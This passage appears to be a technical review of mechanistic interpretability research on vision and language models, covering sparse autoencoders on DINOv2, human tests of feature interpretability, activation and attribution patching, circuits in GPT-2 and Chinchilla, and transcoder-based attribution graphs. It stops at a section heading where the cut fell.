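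Stable concepts could still be wrong, so the researchers also tested the method on collages of four objects, such as different gems, where they knew what the concepts should be. The archetypal SAE's best latent for each object detected it with 94% accuracy on average in DINOv2, compared with 81% for a TopK SAE. It also found some unexpectedly specific concepts in ordinary photographs, including one that was active on barbers but not on their customers.

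### What DINOv2 represents

The Harvard group then used an archetypal SAE in a much larger study, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million images. DINOv2 turns each image into 256 patch tokens and five extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch. The SAE could use about eight concepts per token, and it explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

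DINOv2 learned without labels, but a linear probe on its activations can classify an image, divide it into objects (segmentation) or estimate how far away each part is. The researchers scored each concept's importance to a task by multiplying its average activity by how strongly its direction affects the probe's output. The three tasks relied on largely different concepts.

Classification used the widest range of concepts. Some of the most important were active on the object, but others, which the researchers call "Elsewhere" concepts, were active everywhere except on it. One for "rabbit" was active on the grass and sky around a rabbit and disappeared when the researchers removed the rabbit. A background detector would have stayed active, so the patches of grass seem to carry the information that a rabbit is elsewhere in the picture. A map of where the concept is active would wrongly suggest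 that the model relies on the grass. The researchers got a more accurate map by masking parts of the image and recording which masks removed the concept.

For segmentation, the 50 most important concepts all followed the edges of objects, such as an animal's ears or the outline of a tower, and their directions were unusually similar. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues and recorded which concepts became less active. They found one group that responded to perspective, such as converging lines, another to shadows and soft changes in light, and a third to sudden changes in how fine the texture is. People use similar cues to judge distance with one eye. The groups overlap, and Fel and colleagues say in a blog post about the work that most of the depth concepts respond to a mixture of cues.

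Four of the extra tokens are registers, which engineers added to give the model room for information about the whole image. Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers and tracked properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Only one concept was exclusive to the fifth extra token, the class token, which summarises the image.

### From directions to regions

SAEs are based on what the researchers call the Linear Representation Hypothesis, a version of superposition in which the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles and only a few concepts are active at once. DINOv2 fitted this description only partly. Three concepts were active across the whole dataset, encoding whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Some pairs of concepts, such as white shirts and black shirts, had almost exactly opposite directions. Many other concepts had directions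 that were more alike than random ones would be.

The similarity between entries is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an archetypal SAE tends to produce it. In earlier tests by Fel and colleagues, tying the entries to real data raised a measure of their overlap from 0.728 to 0.973 on the same model. The activations themselves are better evidence. Within one image, the patch tokens form a smooth cloud with few dimensions, and neighbouring parts of an object lie close together. The cloud was still smooth after the researchers removed information about each patch's position in the image, which they had suspected was the only reason for this structure.

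They propose that DINOv2 represents each token as a mix of a few landmarks, which they call archetypes. For example, a patch's activation might be the sum of a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy.

A two-dimensional example with two sets of archetypes shows the geometry. The first set is rabbit (0, 0), fox (4, 0) and cat (0, 4), which are the corners of a triangle. Every point in the triangle is a mixture of the three animals, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The second set is near (0, 0) and far (3, 3), which are the ends of a line on which every point is a distance. Adding each point of the triangle to each point of the line gives a five-sided area called the Minkowski sum of the two shapes, which is the area the triangle covers as it slides along the line. A patch that is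 halfway between rabbit and fox, and a third of the way from near to far, has the activation (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1).

In this picture a concept is a point or a region, and there is a limit to how "fox" an activation can become. Once it reaches the fox corner, pushing it further in the same direction takes it outside the area that real activations occupy. This may explain why steering a model often stops working when the push is too strong.

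The idea fits how transformers work. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, so its output always lies in the region between them, and the sum of all the heads' outputs lies in the Minkowski sum of those regions. Fel and colleagues prove this for attention layers. However, the value vectors change from image to image, and the MLPs also add to the residual stream, so the proof doesn't show that a whole layer has one fixed set of archetypes.

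The researchers acknowledge that the experimental evidence is preliminary. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens more accurately than the SAE did. But the SAE had to use a single dictionary for every image, and almost any method might do well on the tokens of one image if they form a smooth cloud. The archetypes also formed groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. In a third test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths that stepped from one token to a similar one stayed close to it. Those paths were almost certain to stay close, because they run through real tokens.

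The straight lines are a problem for the hypothesis because a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The result is still compatible with the hypothesis if the two tokens use different sets of archetypes, or if real images fill only part of the region. Large gaps between tokens that clearly used the same sets and varied freely within them would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Two other findings would also count against it: that pushing an activation in one direction kept strengthening a concept well past the supposed archetype, or that every image needed its own archetypes.

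Such tests will be difficult because different parts can add up to the same sum. In the drawing, the point (3, 1) could also be a near patch that is three-quarters fox and one-quarter cat. The researchers prove that even the complete region generally does not determine which shapes produced it. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the parts, which would mean studying how the model computed an activation as well as the activation itself.

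### Can people recognise the features?

Researchers chose the names in these studies, such as "barber" and "Elsewhere", by looking at examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a collaboration between Brown and European institutes, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether other people could recognise a model's features, and whether some models had clearer features than others.

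Earlier studies showed people images that activated a feature strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it. People could often answer by elimination. When researchers replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the two models.

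The new study used two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. In both, they saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps of where it appeared in the photographs. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. They scored 50 if the heatmap value there equalled the photograph's average, and 100 if it was the highest in the photograph. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a short sentence. Software scored how well the description matched the photographs (plausibility) and how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

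The researchers tested six vision transformers. Two learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use. A TopK SAE split each model's final activations into features, and the researchers chose about 6,000 across the six models that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covered 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

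| Model | Training | Localizability (chance: 50) | Plausibility (chance: 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
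| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images, on all three measures. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so a feature that seems clear to a researcher may not be. The size of the gap depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP both overtook ViT-S.

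The SAE is another possible source of error. When the researchers trained a second one with a new seed, between 50% and 84% of each model's features had a reasonably close match in the new SAE. Counting only those features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, and both labelled models still scored highest. An SAE may still suit some models better than others. If DINOv2 does represent concepts as regions, its low scores may partly reflect a poor choice of units.

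Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how interpretable a model was and how well it classified images, segmented them into regions or grouped the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability is independent of capability, but six models are too few to support that. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable models might well be harder to interpret, although even the strongest correlation was not significant (p = 0.07). The study does show that the more capable of these six models were not easier to interpret.

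Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. Features were easier to recognise in models whose features covered small areas of the image, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. They were also easier to recognise in models whose broad similarities matched people's judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. Whether a model relied on the same parts of an image as people made little difference. A network trained to match human importance maps, as in the earlier Brown work, may therefore rely on the right parts of an image and still have features that nobody can name. The researchers suggest training models to have more local features. DINOv3's training encourages this, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's, though the two models also differ in other ways.

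### A few blocks, repeated

A dictionary for one layer doesn't explain how earlier layers produced its activations. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) asked whether a vision transformer performs a different calculation at each layer. They compared each token's activations across layers and found that the layers formed a few consecutive groups, with similar activations within each group. But different calculations can produce similar activations, so they tried to replace each group with one layer applied several times.

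They call the replacement Raptor. For a model with 12 layers, it might apply one block seven times and a second block five times. An algorithm chose where to divide the layers, and the researchers trained the blocks to reproduce the original model's activations at every layer, not only the final answer. When they trained each block only on correct inputs from the original model, small errors built up and accuracy fell to 3.9%. Training the blocks on their own earlier outputs fixed this.

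| Model | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, the original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks kept 96% of the original's classification accuracy and three kept 98%. Results for segmentation and depth were weaker, and even four blocks performed worse than the small version of DINOv2. So the repeated blocks reproduce most of the information needed to name an object but lose some spatial detail.

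The groups of layers seem to be real, since swapping layers within a group of DINOv2 preserved its accuracy, while swapping layers between groups made accuracy collapse. But each of Raptor's blocks also receives a learned signal that indicates which layer it is imitating, so the blocks do not repeat exactly the same calculation. Raptor could also imitate untrained transformers even better than trained ones. Part of the repetition therefore comes from the architecture, in which each layer makes a limited change to a running total, rather than from training.

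Jacobs and colleagues argue that their result points to a short underlying algorithm. They use Levin complexity, which measures how simple a calculation is by finding the program p that minimises

length of p + log(running time of p)

Levin complexity counts running time as well as program length, because a very short program might take practically forever. Raptor takes as long to run as the original, but its program only has to store two or three blocks and the number of times to apply each one, so its Levin complexity is lower than expected for 12 separate layers. Strictly, the proof applies only if the repeated blocks match the original exactly, and Raptor's do not. The shorter program is also still hard to read, since each block contains about seven million weights.

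In practice, this may let researchers study the layers as repeated steps of one process. In DINOv2, the direction of each token's activation gradually settled, and after a small disturbance it moved back towards its original path. Patch tokens settled earlier than the class token, which changed direction sharply near the end, when the model gathers information about the whole image. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) builds a transformer from a single repeated block, so researchers can follow the same attention heads and neurons from one step to the next.

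## Which internal components carry out a task, and how?

A dictionary of features describes what an activation contains, but not which parts of the model produced it or how later parts use it. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. They usually find it by changing components one at a time and measuring the effect on the model's answer.

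### Activation patching and path patching

One of the best-studied circuits completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom handed a basket to", where the correct answer is "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. For activation patching, they also need a corrupted prompt, which differs as little as possible from the original, or clean, prompt but has a different answer. For example, changing the second "Tom" to "Anna" makes the answer "Tom".

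They then insert one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom", before it converts scores into probabilities. If the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after patching, the recovery score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

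The head's clean output therefore restores three-quarters of the difference between the two prompts. A score of 0 would mean patching had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean answer. The heads' scores need not sum to 1, because if one head passes the name to another, patching either may restore most of the answer.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting corrupted activations into the clean run. The two directions can give different results. If two heads do the same job, restoring one may repair the corrupted run, while corrupting one in the clean run may not hurt performance.

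A high recovery score doesn't show how a head affects the answer. The head may write the name straight to the output, or it may change what a later head attends to. Path patching separates these routes. At Brown, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe it as four runs of the model, here for the effect of an early head on a later one:

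1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the corrupted prompt with the early head's clean output. Hold the other later heads at their corrupted values, but let the chosen later head recompute its output, and save the result.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again with only that recomputed output inserted, and measure the logit difference.

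Any change in the last run must have travelled from the early head to the later one, though some effects may have passed through an MLP because the Brown researchers let the MLPs recompute throughout. They started with the heads that most affected the output, then searched for the heads that most affected those, and worked backwards through the model.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Patching every component separately takes too long in a large model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and each would need its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run:

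effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

The method takes the gradient at the clean activation. Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every component at once. The researchers then use activation patching to check the components with the largest estimates. This check exposes overestimates, so the greater danger is that an important component gets a low estimate and is never checked.

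They found two common causes of such misses. One is that attention weights level off near 0 and 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second. The first position then gets a weight of 0.998. If patching changes the gap to −6, the weight falls to 0.002, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that the estimated fall is only 0.03. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

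The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the correct answer's score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −10 instead of −9, the estimated total is zero and the method misses the neuron. The researchers' solution, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate becomes 10, so the average is no longer zero. GradDrop needs one backward run per layer.

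Kramár and colleagues tested the corrected method, called AtP*, on Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the other methods they compared, and the corrections helped further. GradDrop mattered less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations varied from prompt to prompt. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they could have missed. They tested only a few sets of prompts, because finding the true effects for comparison took a lot of computation.

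### One circuit for two tasks

In 2022, researchers first mapped the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom in GPT2-Small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. Critics objected that a detailed account of one artificial task revealed little about the rest of the model. If every task had its own circuit, a full list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

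Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for the same circuit in a second task. They used the larger GPT2-Medium and first confirmed that it completes the sentences in much the same way. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "Tom". Mover heads then attend mostly to "Anna" and copy it to the output. A "negative mover" head also lowers the score of the name it attends to.

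In the second task, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The mover heads again copy the answer, and many of the same early heads detect that "pencil" has occurred twice. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where the model relies on content gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. Content gatherer heads bring information about the question to the final position. When the researchers stopped them from attending to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

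The two circuits contained 32 heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the names circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the colours circuit. The figure depends on the cut-off, which kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the search, and the researchers acknowledge that overlap is hard to quantify. By contrast, an earlier circuit for completing a date with a later year shared essentially no heads with the names circuit.

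GPT2-Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

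This experiment tested the explanation but was not a usable repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Almost any way of suppressing the wrong colours would have raised accuracy, so the change in the mover heads, which the researchers had not altered, is more convincing evidence. These heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, as expected from the names circuit.

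More recent work suggests caution about the overlap itself. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. One of their two automated methods is a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does. With this method, and with whole heads and MLPs as the units, a median of 88.6% of the components in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples. But zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points.

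Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the circuit for one example recurred in half of the other examples' circuits. The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. These overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

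These circuits included MLPs, which made up much of what the tasks shared, whereas the Brown circuits contained only heads. Merullo and colleagues had also worked out what each group of heads did and predicted the effect of changing some of them. This work strengthens their case for reuse, because two tasks could share 78% of their components without sharing a procedure.

### Narrow channels between layers

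The inhibition heads can influence the mover heads only through the residual stream, which in GPT2-Small has 768 dimensions and carries the output of every other component too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how the signal gets from one head to another. They started from an existing measure, the composition score, which compares the matrix W₁ that an early head uses to write to the stream with the matrix W₂ that a later head uses to read from it:

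score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

If each matrix used only one direction, the score would be 1 when the two directions matched and 0 when they were at right angles. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. So the researchers used singular value decomposition to split each early head's matrix into 64 parts that each write along one direction. In one inhibition head, a single part matched the mover head far better than the other 63, scoring five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern.

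Moving the signal along one of these directions switched the mover head's attention between the first name and the second, regardless of the names. The direction therefore represents a position in a list rather than a particular person. Other researchers had warned that patching a small subspace can produce misleading effects, so the Brown team also swapped only these signals between pairs of prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

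They then used the channel to explain why GPT2-Small struggles with their Laundry List task, in which a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and leaves the model to supply the missing one. The model gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object. One direction could not select among more than two objects, but three together could. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space, and the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects.

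When the researchers set the signal to a suitable point for the correct object, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the model's normal accuracy on four. As with the colours, they had to know the answer to choose the point. The results support the idea of a channel with limited capacity, but the method depended on years of earlier work on GPT2-Small. It also doesn't work directly for two of the three ways heads can interact in models with rotary position embeddings, which are now standard.

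### How Chinchilla chose a letter

It was unclear whether the same techniques would work on models much larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested them on Chinchilla, which has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Chinchilla is now old too, but the study is still a useful test of how far a circuit explanation holds beyond the prompts used to find it.

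The task was to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller model did better (32%) when the researchers scored the text of its answer instead, so part of its difficulty was in matching an answer to a letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this matching step, not how Chinchilla knew the answer.

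Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each component added directly to the score of each letter. Of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When they patched in the activations of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. The 45 include "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Earlier "content gatherer" heads appear to bring information about the right answer to the final position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

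The researchers next tried to work out what these queries and keys represent. They could compress both to three dimensions without reducing the heads' performance. In one head, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer. One possible explanation was that each corner stood for a place in a list, such as "second item".

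To test whether the heads tracked only position in a list, the researchers changed the answer labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the heads, compressed to the same three dimensions, recovered only a third to a half of the loss in performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed not to contribute at all. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. The heads therefore seem to combine general information about list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers could not use their account to predict the results for unusual labels.

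Part of the circuit's behavior also remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when the researchers patched them. Later components may compensate for a change, in which case patching would partly measure how the model responds to damage rather than how it normally works.

### Words read before their meaning is settled

A circuit can contain all the right steps and still fail because they happen in the wrong order. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024), a collaboration between Brown and Google DeepMind, examines prompts in which someone with a fishing rod sees a bank. When asked whether the bank is a financial institution, a model may wrongly answer yes, especially if unrelated sentences separate the mention of the fishing rod from the question.

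The researchers compare this to a race condition in software, where two processes run in parallel but one needs the other to finish first. In a transformer, one process uses the clue about fishing to update the activation at "bank", while the positions in the question read that activation to produce an answer. If they read it before the update is complete, they get the wrong meaning, and later layers cannot send the corrected version back to earlier ones.

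The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and covered ambiguous words, renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various jobs. Attention to the key word peaked in the middle layers. At about layer 20, roughly halfway through the model, the activation at the end of the prompt began to show which answer the model would give. The researchers also blocked attention to the clue in five layers at a time. This lowered accuracy when the blocked layers were in the first half of the model but had almost no effect when they were later, so the model seems to need to read the clue by about the halfway point.

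To test whether late updates caused the errors, they took the activation at "bank" from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, a method called backpatching. Accuracy rose on all three sets of questions. The improvement might have come from the extra processing the activation received on its second pass, so they repeated the test with the activation frozen between the two layers. The results were similar. Random noise, which they also tried many times per question, helped far less.

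This is good evidence that timing causes some of the errors, but it cannot explain all of them, because in some failures the right meaning of the word did not appear at any layer the researchers examined. Backpatching is not yet a practical fix because someone has to know which word to patch and which layers to use. The researchers counted a pair of questions as repaired if any combination of layers produced both correct answers, so the reported gains are upper limits. Merullo and colleagues had suspected a similar delay in GPT2-Medium, where the content gatherers might finish too late for the inhibition heads to use their signal. Both groups suggest recurrent connections, which would let a model process the same material again.

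### Judging whether two objects are the same

The order of steps also matters in vision models. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), including Serre and Pavlick, trained vision transformers to judge whether two objects had the same colour and shape. In a harder task, the models had to judge whether the relation was the same in two pairs of objects, so two mismatched pairs counted as "same". The researchers focused on a version of CLIP, already trained to match images with text.

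In the first half of CLIP's layers, attention heads mostly moved information within each object. In the second half, they mostly moved it between objects. The researchers call these stages perceptual and relational. On the harder task, attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs, the order a person might follow. Not every model had these stages, and a transformer trained on the basic task from random weights had almost no heads that moved information within an object.

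During the perceptual stage, CLIP stored colour and shape in separate subspaces, so the researchers could replace an object's colour without affecting its shape, and the model's answer changed to match. Lepori wanted this kind of evidence on whether a network handles the colour and shape of a blue circle separately. The replacement worked only in the early layers, before the model had made the comparison.

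They also replaced the colours of both objects with vectors that CLIP had never produced for a real colour. The comparison often still worked for sums of familiar colour vectors and sometimes for blends, but it failed for random vectors. CLIP's comparison therefore extended beyond a fixed list of matching objects, but not to arbitrary inputs. In the harder task, a probe could detect whether each pair matched from about layer 5 onward, but adding the "same" or "different" direction reliably changed the answer only at layer 5. In later layers, the model no longer seemed to use the information at those positions.

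The researchers then tried to produce the two stages in transformers trained from random weights. They added one training term that rewarded separate codes for colour and shape, and another that rewarded attention within objects first and between objects later.

| Task | Added training terms | Test accuracy | Accuracy on new colour-shape combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
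| Compare two objects | Separate codes | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Compare two objects | Order of attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Compare two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Compare two pairs | Separate codes | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Compare two pairs | Order of attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Compare two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either training term was enough for the basic task, but the harder task needed both. Neither term required knowing the answers to the test images, so this use of a mechanistic finding is closer to a real improvement than the repairs to GPT-2. However, the objects were simple shapes that fitted neatly into the transformer's patches, and the study did not identify which heads and MLPs make the comparison.

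### Tracing features through the MLPs

Most of these studies explain attention heads but not much of what the MLPs do. Features from sparse autoencoders do not fill this gap, because one feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features from a much larger set.

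Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction, e, and writes to it along another, d. If nothing else intervenes, an earlier feature s contributes

aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to the input of a later feature t, where aₛ is the activation of s. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.6, the contribution is 1.2. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every prompt. Researchers can therefore separate what the model could do in general from what it did on one occasion. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs.

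In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into a way to diagram the steps behind a single answer. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the circuit, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. Google DeepMind included cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2.

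When transcoder features replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original model's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the transcoders' errors and hold the attention weights at their original values. These corrections force the output to match the original's exactly, but the corrected model may still reach it in a different way.

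The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoders' errors and the possible outputs, and each connection shows how much one node contributed directly to another. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the least important parts typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

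In one example, the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after an opening bracket and the letter N. The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to the output "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out because the attention weights are fixed. The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that adds explanations of the attention weights.

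The researchers check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The results broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, used such graphs and interventions to find mechanisms involved in multi-step reasoning, planning and the suppression of hallucinations.

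### How far does circuit analysis reach in large models?

Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library. According to Hanna and colleagues, it works with models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B and can use Google DeepMind's transcoders. These models are small, and the prompts usually have to be short. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used the graphs to judge whether code was correct. It kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, while an AI agent working on a software project may read thousands of times as much text.

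Circuits can take up a smaller share of a larger model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that they contained 29% to 32% of the connections in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but about 3% in one with 1.4 billion. In the larger model, the circuits alone kept 83% to 94% of the whole model's accuracy, but their full set of output probabilities differed more from the whole model's than in the smallest model. Because a larger model has many more connections, a smaller share of them can still be a larger number to explain.

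How concentrated a model's circuits are may depend more on its design than on its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share keys and values in groups. At similar sizes, Qwen2.5 had more concentrated circuits for three kinds of task. Above a certain size, its circuits for recalling facts shrank to a single bottleneck. The two families also differ in their training data and other details, so the comparison does not prove that shared keys and values are the cause.

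Such differences would make it harder to apply one model's circuits to another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, in models with around 1 billion parameters, circuits for combined tasks varied between architectures. If this also holds for models with 70 billion or more, researchers will have to analyse each leading model separately, although models of the same general type may share broad regularities. The Brown researchers had more success applying circuits from GPT2-Small to GPT2-Medium, but those models have nearly the same design.

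Separate analyses would be more practical if they could be mostly automated. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and description of features, and found groups that could be used to steer Llama 3.1 8B's response to a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. The groups scored as well as human-made groups on automated tests of readability. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals that require an intermediate fact, the method found a group for that fact. They also labelled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention.

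Automation removes much of the labour, but it cannot recover information missing from the graph, such as the reasons for an attention pattern. What counts as a task's circuit may also remain unclear even when circuits are made of features. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that such circuits, like those made of larger components or single neurons, are not both consistent across examples and specific to one task.

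## Do language models process language and knowledge as people do?

Pavlick's group at Brown tests whether language models have concepts and follow rules, using tools that can also show which attention heads complete a sentence such as "Tom handed a basket to". Pavlick called a similar task boring in an interview with Quanta Magazine, but she thinks the tools for describing it are essential for answering deeper questions.

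### What would count as a concept or a rule

Pavlick assumes that using a word meaningfully requires a concept, though she accepts that not everyone agrees. To show that a model has the concept "apple", researchers would have to find something inside it that represents apples and causally affects some outputs but not others. This could be a subset of the weights or a geometric pattern.

Researchers can test for rules in a similar way. A model that gives Paris as the capital of France and Warsaw as the capital of Poland may have memorised the two facts separately, or it may have one operation, "find the capital", that it applies to any country. If it has such an operation, researchers should be able to take it from a run about Poland, insert it into a run about China and get "Beijing". If the component that produces "Warsaw" does nothing useful for China, that counts against a rule. The attention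 heads that GPT2-Medium uses in both the names and colours tasks are related evidence, since they do the same job on different material.

Some of the group's tests measure only behaviour. A language model has never seen a colour, but it might have learned how colours relate to one another. The researchers gave a model the numerical codes that computers use for some colours and asked it for the code of a new one. Because the real codes are common in training data, the researchers shifted all of them, so that "yellow", for example, was paired with the code for green. The model gave suitably shifted codes for other colours, so it wasn't just reciting memorised codes. The test doesn't show how the model stores these relations.

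### One vector for many capitals

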